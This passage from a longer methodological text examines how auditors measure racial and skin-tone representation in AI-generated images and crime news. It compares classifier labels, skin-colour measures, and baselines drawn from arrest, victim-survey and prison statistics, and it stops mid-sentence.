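Most larger audits use software to classify race. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested two widely used face classifiers, DeepFace and FairFace, on 25 images from each of four generators, using the majority vote of three people as the correct label. DeepFace disagreed with the human labels on race 38.32% of the time and FairFace 19.63%. The paper calls these figures "accuracy", but they must be error rates, because it chooses FairFace for its lower error rate. On gender, FairFace disagreed with them only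 1.87% of the time.

These percentages exactly match 41 and 21 errors among 107 faces, so some of the 100 images probably contained more than one face. With so few faces, FairFace's margin of error is about 7.5 points, and its true error rate on race could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 27%. Even 12% would be large compared with many of the gaps auditors hope to detect.

Mucher and colleagues at the University of Virginia used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can read images as well as text, to classify the race of people in 45,000 images. They told it to put each person in exactly one of five categories: white, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or other. They then compared the results with census data. Two team members independently classified a random sample of 300 images to check the labels.

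The two human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.786, and Gemini's agreement with them averaged 0.715. By a common convention, both values count as "substantial" agreement. Agreement was much lower for the Hispanic category, at 0.463 among all three raters, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters. In disagreements about Hispanic faces, the competing label was white 59% of the time and Asian 33% of the time.

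The humans also disagreed with each other about Hispanic faces, so a better classifier would not remove the problem. People of Latin American origin may have ancestors from several continents, and no set of facial features marks them as a group. By contrast, the Los Angeles coders' agreement on suspects works out to a kappa of about 0.92. They were trained and could also use names, relatives and spoken descriptions, whereas a standard portrait of a generated person shows only a face.

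### Measuring skin tone instead

Some researchers avoid racial labels and measure skin tone instead, because it is visible in the picture. The oldest common scale is the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to sort skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. Auditors can't observe that reaction in a generated face, so they have to estimate its type from its colour. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, also note that the scale is skewed towards lighter skin.

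They used the Monk scale, which has ten shades and covers dark skin more fully. They first tested three AI models and 60 volunteers on photographs of 19 real people whose Monk shades were already recorded. When they grouped the shades into light, medium and dark, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini chose the right group 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.714. The volunteers averaged 59% and a kappa of 0.34, and the best volunteer reached a kappa of 0.60.

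This does not prove that AI models judge skin tone better than people in general. The researchers recruited the volunteers through posters with QR codes at a Munich university and did not give them anything like 30 hours of training. The test also used photographs of real people, while the later audit used generated portraits, where lighting and skin texture may differ. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge this second problem.

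Other auditors measure skin colour directly instead of using the scales. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan used a program that finds the skin in an image and converts its colour into CIELAB, a system with three coordinates. L* runs from dark to light, a* from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. They used a* and b* to calculate a hue angle, which shows how red or yellow the skin is. Equal distances in CIELAB are meant to look like equal differences in colour, which is not true of the red, green and blue values that a computer stores.

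The measurement is repeatable, but it depends on lighting as well as skin tone. A shadow lowers L* just as darker skin does. Wilson and colleagues added "neutral background, daylight" to every prompt to reduce this problem.

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) combined the two approaches. They calculated the individual typology angle, a number based on the skin's lightness and yellowness, and converted it into a Fitzpatrick type. Wilson and colleagues object that this angle was designed mainly for Caucasian skin. Nizam and Davis repeated their analysis with the Monk scale and found the same pattern, so their results probably don't depend on the choice of scale.

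Skin tone cannot stand in for race, however. Many South Asian people have darker skin than many African Americans, and Latinos range from very light to very dark. In the Virginia audit, the faces that Gemini labelled Black had an average lightness (L*) of 31.5 in one generator's images and about 50 in another's. An auditor who measures skin tone also has fewer baselines to choose from, because the United States census records race but not skin tone.

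### How labelling errors create false gaps

Suppose a generator produces 100 pictures, and human viewers would call 60 of the people white and 20 Latino, the same shares as in the population. If a classifier labels 30% of the Latino images as white, six of the 20 are counted as white instead. The measured Latino share falls from 20% to 14%, and the white share rises from 60% to 66%. The auditor would report that the generator underrepresents Latinos by 6 points, with a representation ratio of 0.70, although its output matches the population.

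The size of the false gap depends on which mistakes the classifier makes, not just how many. The classifier in this example made six mistakes, so it was 94% accurate. A second classifier might make the same six mistakes and also label six of the white images as Latino. It would be only 88% accurate, but its errors would cancel, giving the correct Latino share of 20%.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) reports this kind of effect with real classifiers. Two classifiers with very similar average accuracy produced different errors in the measured shares because their accuracy varied by class. Overall accuracy alone is therefore not enough for readers to judge the gaps an audit reports.

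An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them. Let s be the share of Latino images as humans would label them, h the proportion of those that the classifier also labels Latino, and f the proportion of all other images that it wrongly labels Latino. The measured share m is then:

m = h × s + f × (1 − s)

Rearranging gives s = (m − f) / (h − f). In the first example m is 0.14, h is 0.70 and f is zero, so the corrected share is 0.20. The auditor has to estimate h and f from a hand-labelled sample, and any errors in that sample carry into the correction. The correction becomes unstable when h and f are close, because the formula then divides by a small number.

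Automatic classifiers can also overcount Latinos, the opposite of the error in the example above. In the Virginia audit, Gemini tended to label faces Hispanic when the human reviewers called them white, which would raise the measured Hispanic share and lower the white share.

Labelling errors probably don't fully explain the shortage of Latino suspects on Los Angeles news. If students had mistaken many Latinos for white, white people probably wouldn't have been underrepresented by 7 points. The "other" category had a surplus of 9 points, but even if all of those people were Latino, Latinos would still be 9 points short, which is more than the 6-point margin of error. Among felony suspects, Latinos were 13 points short and the "other" category had no surplus. Only Black people were overrepresented in that group, and the students are unlikely to have mistaken that many Latinos for Black people.

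An auditor could also limit false gaps by labeling the baseline with the same tool as the images, for example by running one classifier on generated doctors and on photographs of real doctors. If the classifier labels 30% of Latinos as white in both sets and makes no other mistakes, a true Latino share of 20% in each set would be measured as 14%, and no false gap would appear. However, a real gap would shrink. True shares of 10% and 20% would be measured as 7% and 14%, so the difference would fall from 10 points to 7, although the ratio would still be one half. The auditor would also need to check that the classifier makes the same mistakes on generated faces as on real ones, because the method depends on it.

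### Using the same categories

If the images and the baseline were labeled with different racial categories, comparing them would show a false gap even if every label were correct. Both therefore need the same categories, as in the Los Angeles study.

Image auditors often find it difficult to match their racial categories to those in their baseline statistics. Cordero and colleagues labelled 27.3% of their generated doctors white, 28.9 points below the figure in the statistics they used. But they also labelled 21.2% Middle Eastern, a category for which those statistics had no figure. American official statistics long counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white. If the figures for doctors did too, the two groups should be combined before the comparison, which raises the generated share to 48.5% and reduces the shortfall to 7.7 points.

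The same study used "other" for people whose race the researcher could not identify. In official statistics the word usually refers to people from smaller groups, so comparing the two categories is not very informative. This matters most for musicians, 25.3% of whom were coded as "other" in the study.

Counting Latinos raises a similar problem because the United States has traditionally asked about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions. Suppose a country is 60% non-Latino white and 20% Latino, and that Latinos who also describe themselves as white make up 12% of the population. Official tables could then give the white share as either 60% or 72%. If a classifier treats "white" and "Latino" as mutually exclusive labels, its results should be compared with the 60% figure. Using 72% would create a false white deficit of 12 points. The same choice arises with some prison statistics.

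When two sets of racial categories differ, the auditor can usually merge the finer ones, for example by counting Middle Eastern people as white. Splitting a broad category requires more data, so the baseline with the fewest categories often limits how detailed an audit can be.

Merging categories does not always make a baseline and a measurement comparable. Nizam and Davis used racial statistics to decide how many pictures of each group to request, but measured the results by skin tone. They recognised that race and skin tone do not correspond one to one, so they calculated a distance from the target only when the target was a set of skin tones. For racial targets, they reported only whether the pictures had become lighter or darker.

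## National news and police Facebook posts compared with arrests

In the 1990s, Black people made up a larger share of suspects on Los Angeles television than of arrests. In *The Changing Misrepresentation of Race and Crime on Network and Cable News* (2015), Dixon and Charlotte Williams found the reverse on national television. Black people were 19% of the violent perpetrators on screen but 39% of the people arrested for violent crime.

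The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Muslims and Latinos much more prominent in TV crime news* describes how Dixon and Williams took 146 episodes from a digital archive at the University of California, Los Angeles. The episodes aired between 2008 and 2012 on ABC, CBS, NBC, PBS, CNN, Fox News, MSNBC and the Spanish-language network Univision. The researchers chose programmes that focused on breaking news rather than commentary. Trained students watched the episodes and collected the data. Only 90 of the episodes contained crime stories, which Dixon considered too few to compare one programme with another.

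The arrest figures came from the Uniform Crime Reports, in which the FBI publishes the counts it receives from local police. Dixon and Williams also found that Black people were 22% of homicide victims on the news but 48% of those in the national crime reports. According to The Daily Illini's *Television news misrepresents Latinos and Muslims, University professor finds* (2015), the news overrepresented white victims by 11 percentage points and victims of other races by 14.

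### Too many or too few

Black people made up 13% of the United States population in 2005, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Black Victims of Violent Crime*. The 19% on television is 6 points above their share of the population and 20 points below their share of arrests. The representation ratio is 1.46 with the population as the baseline and 0.49 with arrests. Depending on the baseline, an auditor could use the same broadcasts to accuse the networks of exaggerating Black violence or of hiding half of it.

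Showing that the 19% share is below the 39% share for arrests takes much less evidence than showing that it is above 13%. By the usual formula for the margin of error, the first comparison needs about 15 perpetrators and the second about 165. To reach 165, the 90 episodes with crime stories would have to average nearly two perpetrators each.

The baseline for homicide victims is more reliable than the one for perpetrators, because police decide whom to arrest but have little influence over who is counted as killed. The finding that national news underrepresents Black victims therefore holds even if arrest records are badly biased.

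Dixon suggested that national newsrooms had become less interested in ordinary crime and more in threats from abroad. Muslims were 81% of the people described as domestic terrorists on national news programmes but 6% of the domestic terrorism suspects in FBI reports. Latinos were 97% of the immigrants accused of crimes on these programmes, compared with 47% of all immigrants.

The terrorism figures compare suspects with suspects, but the immigration figures compare accused immigrants with immigrants in general. Dixon and Williams would have needed the Latino share of arrested immigrants to tell whether the news chose accused immigrants fairly. The 50-point gap could be larger or smaller against that baseline.

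### What changes from city to city

National news is a poor guide to local news. In Dixon's repeat study, which covered the same years, Los Angeles stations matched the official records for Black perpetrators but overrepresented white homicide victims. The Journalist's Resource reports that white people were 35% of the homicide victims on those stations and 13% in the records.

A study of one city can't show whether its stations are typical. Bjornstrom, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Race and Ethnic Representations of Lawbreakers and Victims in Crime News*, used a national study of television coverage instead. They modelled how the reported race of violent perpetrators and victims depended on each story's details and wider context. This let them test explanations such as racial threat, the theory that a majority becomes more hostile to a minority as the minority grows.

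Comparing many cities also requires a separate baseline for each one, because a national average would hide errors in both directions. For example, a station where 30% of the suspects on screen are Black overrepresents Black people if they make up 15% of local arrests, but underrepresents them if they make up 50%.

### Police posts on Facebook

Grunwald, Nyarko and Rappaport (2022) dealt with this problem in *Police agencies on Facebook overreport on Black suspects* by matching each agency's posts to its own arrests. They collected about 11 million Facebook posts made by almost 14,000 agencies between 2010 and 2019.

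Stanford Law School's *How Social Media Posts Shape Our Perceptions About Crime* explains that researchers found posts that mentioned race by searching the text for words such as "Black", "Hispanic" and "Caucasian". Since "black" may describe a car and "Brown" may be a surname, they then used an algorithm, originally built to mask racial descriptions in police reports, to check that each word referred to race.

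The researchers labelled a random sample of 990 of the remaining posts by hand and used them to train classifiers, including a version of the language model BERT. They repeated the training ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the labelled posts for testing. Using the classifiers, they found about 100,000 posts about crime that mentioned a suspect's race. They kept the roughly 70,000 that concerned murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, theft or vehicle theft, because the FBI's arrest data are more complete for these offences.

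On average, Black suspects appeared in 32% of an agency's posts but made up 20% of its arrests. The researchers call this 12-point gap overreporting. They found it in every category of violent crime, so an emphasis on violent offences can't fully explain it, though it might fully explain the gap on Los Angeles television.

Suspects still at large don't explain the gap either. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Julian Nyarko Researches Effects of Calling Out Black Suspects* (2022), Nyarko says the pattern was similar when the researchers counted only posts about people the police had already arrested.

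But the 32% is a share of the posts that mention race, not of all posts about suspects. An agency might post about 100 suspects, 20 of them Black, in line with its arrests. If it mentions race for 10 of the Black suspects and 21 of the other 80, Black suspects will make up 32% of the posts that mention race. The agency would have chosen its cases fairly but mentioned race almost twice as often when the suspect was Black. This could still encourage a stereotype, but the remedy would be to change how officers write posts rather than which arrests they publicise.

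### Local and national arrest rates

The researchers compared the posts with both local and aggregate arrest statistics, according to *Police agencies significantly overrepresent Black suspects in Facebook posts, study finds* (2022), a University of Chicago press release. A hypothetical example shows why the local figures are needed. A city and a town each make 1,000 arrests. Half of the people arrested in the city are Black, compared with 10% in the town, so the combined share is 30%. The city's police publish 90 posts and the town's police publish 10, and each agency's posts match the racial makeup of its own arrests. Black suspects then appear in 46 of the 100 posts, 16 points above their combined share of arrests, even though neither agency overrepresented them.

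Agency-level figures avoid this error, but they don't measure what people see, since users also come across posts from other places. Grunwald and his colleagues therefore estimated "overexposure", which includes posts from agencies up to 300 miles away. By this measure, Facebook posts overrepresented Black suspects by 25 percentage points relative to local arrest rates. Black suspects made up an average of 18% of local arrests, but about 43% of the suspects in posts that users were likely to see.

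This estimate is less certain than the 12-point gap. The researchers couldn't observe who saw which post, and they used the same radius for rural areas and large cities.

Overexposure also reflects both what agencies choose to post and where residents live. In the example, a town resident who sees all 100 posts is overexposed to Black suspects by 36 points, while a city resident who sees the same posts is underexposed by 4. In the real results, overexposure similarly rose with the share of non-Black residents, and the exceptions were Hawaii and parts of the South with large Black populations. Geography probably isn't the whole explanation, because Nyarko says overreporting was also greater in whiter areas.

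Overexposure also rose with the Republican vote, from roughly zero in counties where Republicans won 25% of the presidential vote to about 25 points where they won 75%. The study was descriptive and did not identify the cause. Sheriffs' offices and ordinary police departments overreported to a similar extent, which Nyarko takes as evidence against the explanation that Republican voters elect sheriffs who care less about racial disparities.

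Hardly any agencies in Illinois and Florida report their arrests to the FBI, so the national result provides little information about either state.

### Do arrests measure offending?

All these comparisons treat arrest records as the standard. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) sets out the case against doing so, citing a meta-analysis which found that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones, and some criminologists' estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest a Black person for an offence.

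If police arrested Black offenders at twice the rate of other offenders, a 39% Black share of arrests would correspond to about 24% of offenders. National news, at 19%, would still show too few Black perpetrators, but the gap would shrink from 20 points to 5. The same correction would make the police Facebook pages look worse, because it would lower their 20% baseline to about 11%.

By contrast, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that arrest rates for violent crime were generally higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. Part of the difference arose because agencies in areas with a larger share of Black offenders tended to make arrests less often. The racial gap within a single agency was usually smaller than the gap for its whole state.

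*Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) accounted for crimes that victims never report. Incidents with Black offenders were slightly more likely to be reported to the police. Including unreported crimes reduced the racial gap in arrest rates for robbery and nearly eliminated it for assaults.

These findings may be compatible. The meta-analysis looks at officers' decisions about suspects, while the other studies start from offences, and the police may never find the offender. Officers could be more likely to arrest the Black suspects they meet and still solve fewer crimes in the places where many Black offenders live. The studies of violent crime also don't show what happens with offences such as drug possession, where the number of arrests depends heavily on where the police look.

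### What victims report

Victim surveys can be used to check arrest data because they don't depend on police decisions. In the National Crime Victimization Survey, a large sample of Americans report crimes they have experienced, including the offender's apparent race. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), a US Department of Justice report, compared the survey's results with FBI arrest data.

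The following table compares Beck's figures for rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault with figures for an imaginary news programme. On the programme, 19% of perpetrators are Black, as Dixon and Williams found, and 18% are Hispanic, a figure invented for the example. "Black" here excludes people of Hispanic origin.

| Baseline, 2018 | Black share, in % | News gap, in points | Hispanic share, in % | News gap, in points |
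|---|---|---|---|---|
| US population | 12.5 | +6.5 | 18.3 | −0.3 |
| Offenders described by victims | 35.9 | −16.9 | 15.5 | +2.5 |
| Offenders in crimes reported to police | 42.8 | −23.8 | 12.0 | +6.0 |
| People arrested | 36.1 | −17.1 | 21.4 | −3.4 |

For Black perpetrators, using the victim survey instead of arrests as the baseline hardly changes the result, but using the population reverses it. Beck found no statistically significant difference between the Black share of arrests and either survey figure.

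Whether the programme shows too few or too many Hispanic perpetrators depends on whether it is compared with arrests or with the victim survey. Part of the difference may come from the labels, since victims can't always tell whether an attacker is Hispanic. In the survey's data on violent crime generally, they could not determine this in 9% of incidents with a single offender. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation (2021), an advocacy group, therefore argued that the discrepancy was "not necessarily evidence of bias", though the discrepancy doesn't show that the arrests were fair either.

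The survey has other limits as a baseline for news. It relies on interviews with victims, so it leaves out homicide, which crime reporters often cover. Stereotypes may also have affected what victims noticed and remembered. In two-thirds of the violent incidents Beck examined, however, the victim knew or had previously seen at least one offender.

More recent figures are similar. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that Black people were 12.2% of the population aged 12 or older that year, and that victims described the offender as Black in 27.7% of violent incidents. The 27.7% includes simple assault, which lowers it, and excludes the 19% of incidents in which the offender's race was unknown. A programme in which 19% of perpetrators were Black would be about 7 points above the population share and 9 points below the share in victims' descriptions.

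The 2024 figure also counts incidents rather than people. In 2018, Black people made up 28.9% of offenders in the survey but took part in about 25% of incidents, because they more often offended in groups. A researcher who counts every person on screen should use the figure for offenders.

Convictions require stronger proof than arrests, so they exclude many people whom the police wrongly accused. But they also depend on the decisions of prosecutors, juries, judges and defendants who accept plea bargains, and prison counts depend on sentence length as well. Convictions usually come long after the first news report. They are a suitable baseline for coverage of people found guilty, but a poor one for nightly news about suspects.

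### The case for arrests

Reporters rarely hear about crimes that victims and witnesses do not report to the police, who learned of only about 48% of violent victimisations in 2024. An arrest, by contrast, gives a reporter a name, a charge and often a photograph. If the question is whether an editor chose fairly from the available stories, arrest data represent those stories more closely than a victim survey or a census does.

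This argument is strongest for police Facebook pages. An agency has a record of everyone it has arrested and decides which cases to publicise. Even if it arrests too many Black people, any higher Black share in its posts about completed arrests than in the arrests themselves must come from which cases it posts or how it describes the suspects.

The stories available to television stations may already be skewed. In Axios' *Police Facebook pages overrepresent Black suspects* (2022), Rappaport said that local stations copy text from police pages into their reports. If a station picked at random from posts with the average racial shares, 32% of the suspects it reported on would be Black, compared with 20% of people arrested. Its coverage would overrepresent Black suspects by 12 percentage points even if the newsroom had no racial preference.

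Researchers can measure reporters' choices more directly by tracking coverage of individual events. Bagley and colleagues linked articles to specific shootings and found that mass and school shootings in white neighbourhoods received roughly twice as much coverage as those in neighbourhoods of colour. For shootings by police officers, the pattern was reversed. Such preferences could help explain why Dixon and Williams found so few Black homicide victims on national news, although Bagley and colleagues studied newspaper and web articles rather than television.

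## Generated pictures of prisoners compared with prison statistics

In June 2023, Bloomberg News published a test of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using prison statistics as one baseline. Its reporters generated 300 faces for each of 14 occupations and for each of three words connected with crime: "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". They compared skin tones by averaging the colour of the pixels in the faces. More than 80% of the "inmate" faces had darker skin, although Bloomberg reported that people of colour made up less than half of federal prisoners.

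Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), a radio interview with the reporters, presented their results as evidence that AI amplifies bias instead of just copying it. For the "inmate" pictures, that conclusion depends on the prison figures. Chance can't explain the reported gap of more than 30 percentage points, since the margin of error for 300 pictures is about 4.5 points.

### Hispanic prisoners in the federal figures

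The Federal Bureau of Prisons reports race on its *Inmate Race* page and lists Hispanic prisoners as a group on a separate page for ethnicity. In one older set of the bureau's figures, prisoners were 58.3% white, 38.4% Black and 3.3% other. These shares add up to 100%, so every Hispanic prisoner must be counted in one of the three groups.

For this reason, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025) had to estimate the number of Hispanic federal prisoners from another data set. It estimates that 45,684 of the 156,627 people in the federal system at the end of 2023 were Hispanic. Another 47,472, or 30% of the total, were white and not Hispanic. If all the Hispanic prisoners were counted as white, the white share would be 59% and people of colour would make up only 41%.

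This is very probably how Bloomberg arrived at "less than half". If Hispanic prisoners are counted as a separate group, people of colour make up about 70% of federal prisoners. A later count in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals in the Federal Bureau of Prisons* is almost the same: 35% Black, 31% Hispanic, 30% white and 5% other in September 2025.

### Federal and state prisons

Federal prisons hold only 12% of American prisoners, and those prisoners are not typical of the rest. Mueller and Kluckow report that, among people serving more than a year, 34% of federal prisoners and 22% of state prisoners were Hispanic. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Profile of Prison Inmates, 2016* (2021), which relies on a survey of prisoners, gives 37% and 21%. The word "inmate" doesn't specify a federal prison, so the state and federal systems together make a better baseline than federal prisons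 alone.

Prison records also differ from prisoners' own answers. Alabama reported no Hispanic prisoners among 27,181 people, and Maine does not track Hispanic origin. Mueller and Kluckow therefore adjusted most of their figures to match surveys in which prisoners described themselves. The table compares both versions with a generated share of 80%, the minimum Bloomberg reported. "People of colour" here means everyone outside the non-Hispanic white group, including the few whose race is unknown.

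| US prisoners, end of 2023 | White, in % | People of colour, in % | Gap for "inmate", in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, with all Hispanic prisoners counted as white | 59 | 41 | +39 |
| Federal, from records | 30 | 70 | +10 |
| Federal, adjusted to prisoners' answers | 24 | 76 | +4 |
| State, from records | 41 | 59 | +21 |
| State, adjusted to prisoners' answers | 32 | 68 | +12 |
| State and federal, from records | 39 | 61 | +19 |
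| State and federal, adjusted to prisoners' answers | 31 | 69 | +11 |

The gap shrinks to between 4 and 10 points when measured against federal prisoners, the baseline Bloomberg chose, and a 4-point gap is within the margin of error. It is 11 to 19 points against all prisoners. The representation ratio falls from nearly 2 to between 1.16 and 1.31.

Prison staff's records may match apparent race better than prisoners' own answers do, which would favour the 19-point figure. But records from states such as Alabama clearly miss Hispanic prisoners. *The Measurement Divide* (Sabol, Johnson and Lynch, 2024) shows how much the choice of data source matters. In 2020, Hispanic adults were nearly three times as likely as white adults to be in a state prison according to one source, but only 1.5 times as likely according to another.

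### Skin tone and race

Even the corrected figures compare skin tone in the pictures with race in the prisons. A Hispanic prisoner with light skin counts as a person of colour in the statistics, but Bloomberg's method would class a generated picture of the same person as lighter-skinned. The statistics therefore probably overstate how many prisoners the method would have classed as darker-skinned.

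The pictures overstate the share of prisoners with darker skin, but the size of the gap is a guess because prisons do not publish data on skin tone. Suppose the method classed 90% of Black prisoners, half of Hispanic prisoners, 10% of white prisoners and half of everyone else as having darker skin. With the adjusted national shares, about 51% of prisoners would then be classed as darker-skinned, 29 percentage points less than in the pictures. Bloomberg's "less than half" could be roughly right for skin tone, though the article reached it by counting Hispanic people as white.

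The surplus would disappear only if the method classed every prisoner of colour as darker, along with more than a third of the white ones. Dim lighting might cause it to class some white faces as darker, since a generator may well place prisoners in darker rooms than doctors. Adding "daylight" to the prompt, as Wilson and colleagues did, would help test this. An auditor could also run the same program on photographs of real prisoners, which some states publish.

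The 2023 model therefore probably generated a larger share of dark-skinned prisoners than American prisons hold, but the evidence is compatible with a difference of either 11 or 29 percentage points. The prompt also didn't name a country, and "inmate" can mean someone in a local jail, whom these prison figures mostly leave out.

### One prison population, several baselines

A prompt that names a crime needs a narrower baseline than the prompt "inmate". The following shares come from Mueller and Kluckow's counts of people serving sentences of more than a year in state prisons at the end of 2022, grouped by their most serious offence.

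| Most serious offence | White, in % | Black, in % | Hispanic, in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 17 | 51 | 22 |
| Murder | 24 | 41 | 20 |
| Drug offences other than possession | 38 | 28 | 17 |
| Rape or sexual assault | 40 | 20 | 27 |
| Larceny or theft | 53 | 24 | 10 |
| All offences | 32 | 33 | 22 |

If half of a model's pictures of criminals showed Black people, that share would match the Black share for robbery but be twice the Black share for theft. The closest row to Bloomberg's "drug dealer" is drug offences other than possession, which are mostly trafficking, and White people are the largest group in that row.

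That row is still a weak baseline for drug dealers. Drug arrests depend heavily on where the police look, as the dispute over arrest records showed, and only some arrests end in prison. Year-end counts also give more weight to long sentences, since someone who serves ten years appears in about ten times as many annual counts as someone who serves one. This weighting is right for "inmate", which describes people who are in prison at a given moment, but not for "drug dealer". Sentence length would distort counts of prison admissions less.

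German figures on women show how far convictions and prison counts can differ. According to *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), women are 18% of the people German courts sentence but 5.6% of those in jail. If 10% of a model's pictures of criminals showed women, an auditor would find too few women compared with the sentencing figure and too many compared with the jail figure.

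The paper uses such statistics as an upper limit. It aims to make generated pictures more diverse without showing women in criminal scenes more often than the records would support. This target is normative and makes an exception for unflattering roles, so the choice between 18% and 5.6% has practical consequences for anyone who writes or rewrites the prompts.

### Comparisons that need no prison record

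Two of the three comparisons that Dixon and Linz used for crime news require only the pictures. In one of these, the intergroup comparison, Bloomberg found at least four darker-skinned inmates for every lighter-skinned one. Whether that is too many depends on what the ratio should be, as it did for the Los Angeles suspects. Equal numbers would give a ratio of 1, while the adjusted national prison shares would give about 2.2 people of colour for every white person.

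An auditor could make an interrole comparison between a model's pictures for "inmate" and its pictures for "judge". Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the inmates and 15% of the judges have darker skin. The 65-point difference shows that the choice of role changes the skin tone of the people the model draws. This difference doesn't depend on how prison statistics count Hispanic prisoners, and some measurement errors cancel because the same program measures both sets.

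But accurate pictures would also show a difference between prisoners and judges. If people of colour were 69% of real prisoners and 25% of real judges, that difference would be 44 points, leaving only 21 points of the difference in the generated pictures to explain. To work this out, the auditor needs records for both roles and so has to make two interreality comparisons, each between generated pictures and real records.

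Comparing images for "inmate" with images for a neutral prompt such as "a person", rather than with prison statistics, measures how much the word "inmate" changes the skin tones. If 70% of the neutral faces also had darker skin, the word would account for only 10 percentage points of the 80% found for "inmate". Comparing inmates with judges can't separate a tendency to darken prisoners from a tendency to lighten judges.

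### Prompts with no matching record

For many crime prompts, an auditor can only compare pictures with each other. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion to generate 100 face photographs for each of ten kinds of people, including "a thug", "a person stealing" and "a terrorist". They judged that the first two prompts produced faces with dark skin and features stereotypically associated with Black people, and that the third produced brown faces with dark hair and beards.

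The researchers used official statistics only for occupations, where comparable figures existed. For the crime prompts, they relied on their own reading of the pictures and on research about stereotypes, and they showed ten randomly chosen pictures for each prompt. This is enough to show that the stereotypes appeared. But without a count of faces by race, readers can't tell from the descriptions whether 60 or 100 of the "thugs" looked Black, or whether a later model does better.

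No record covers everyone who steals. Many thefts never reach the police, and "thief" can mean a shoplifter, a burglar or an employee who takes money from a till. The closest prison figure is the larceny row in the table above, where 53% of prisoners are white and 24% are Black. Larceny is too narrow a category to give a precise baseline, but these figures don't support drawing thieves as mostly Black.

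A baseline for "thug" is even harder to choose, because the word is an insult and not a crime that someone can be convicted of. The same is true of "an illegal person", for which Bianchi and colleagues also got brown faces. An auditor can still compare the images for such prompts with those for "a person". A large change in apparent race would show which group the model associates with the insult, and the developer couldn't defend the result by citing the true racial makeup of thugs, because there is no such figure.

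Records of terrorism depend on who defines the crime and where. The FBI figures that Dixon and Williams used covered domestic suspects in the United States, only 6% of whom were Muslim. A worldwide count of attacks could give a very different figure. Neither count would give the share of terrorists who look Middle Eastern, because religion isn't visible in a face. An auditor who picked a country and a decade after seeing the pictures could probably find a record to support either conclusion about whether they were biased.

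Bianchi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a model cannot draw the face of a poor person without making harmful assumptions, because poverty is not a facial feature. The same is true of theft, so on this view no racial distribution would be correct for "the face of a person stealing", and a model would do better to draw the act or decline to draw a face. The objection is weaker for "inmate", since a picture can show a uniform or a cell without relying on the face.

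### Crime prompts on later models

*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, both from 2024, drew terrorists in masks, so no ethnicity was visible. Their images of "thugs" were also less skewed than those of the older SDXL, which drew a Black face in all four of its images.

Four pictures are too few for a precise estimate. By an exact calculation, four Black faces in four attempts are compatible with a true share as low as 40%. Masked faces are another difficulty, similar to the one crime-news coders have when a story never shows the suspect. If a model masks 90 of 100 terrorists, the racial shares describe only the other ten, so an auditor should report how many faces were hidden.

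The paper also tested prompts that language models had rewritten to make the pictures more varied. Mistral's version of the "thug" prompt produced four white men, which reversed the skew without adding variety. ChatGPT's version produced a woman in gang-style clothing, a biker, a masked graffiti sprayer and a hooded man in an alley. For "terrorist", ChatGPT wrote only one prompt that avoided Arab-looking men, and its pictures were still not diverse.

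Journalists may use generators to illustrate the kind of stories that Dixon and Linz coded from television. For *Pixels of Prejudice*, Elhosary (2025) used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in August 2024 to make 1,200 news pictures on seven topics. The topic closest to crime news was terrorism, with four pictures for each of 36 prompts. These pictures almost always showed Arabs or Middle Eastern people with aggressive expressions, often in Western places under attack.

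When Elhosary asked for Western terrorists, the model drew Western-looking people, but they appeared less threatening, and some pictures still included a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with Arab dress. Counting faces by race would have missed these differences in how the pictures treated each group. Entman's study of suspects in Chicago also looked at treatment.

The study's numerical test would have missed the terrorism pattern too. Across all seven topics, when the prompt did not specify ethnicity, 292 people looked Western, 128 Arab, 48 Black and 20 Asian. Elhosary reports a chi-squared value of 367, which is what these counts give if each group should have a quarter of the pictures. By that unstated baseline, the Arab share of 26% is close to the expected 25%. The combined counts don't show that Arabs filled the pictures of terrorists while Western people dominated those about health and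 the economy.

The 488 pictures are also not independent, because Elhosary notes that the four pictures for each prompt hardly differed. The sample is closer to 122 separate results. Dividing the chi-squared value by four gives about 92, still far above the threshold of 7.8. A more serious limit is that 230 of the 300 prompts were follow-ups, which Elhosary wrote to counter stereotypes in earlier pictures, so the totals reflect her choice of prompts as well as the model's tendencies.

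Two models from 2025 still drew people with a criminal record differently from people without one. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave artificial faces to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT-image-1-mini. They asked each model to make the person look Hispanic, Asian, Black or white, and to show them as someone with or without a criminal record. The instructions ruled out mugshots, signs and placards. In a second version of the prompt, they asked for a character in a thriller who turns out to be innocent or to have a record.

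They then trained classifiers to tell the two sets of pictures apart. Average accuracy for Gemini's pictures was 77% under the plain wording and 71% under the thriller wording. For GPT's pictures, it was 86% and 87%. If the image models had ignored the criminal record, the classifiers would have been right about half the time, as they were when both sets came from the same kind of request.

These accuracies translate into the total variation distance. For two sets of equal size, even a perfect classifier can be right no more than (1 + TVD)/2 of the time, so:

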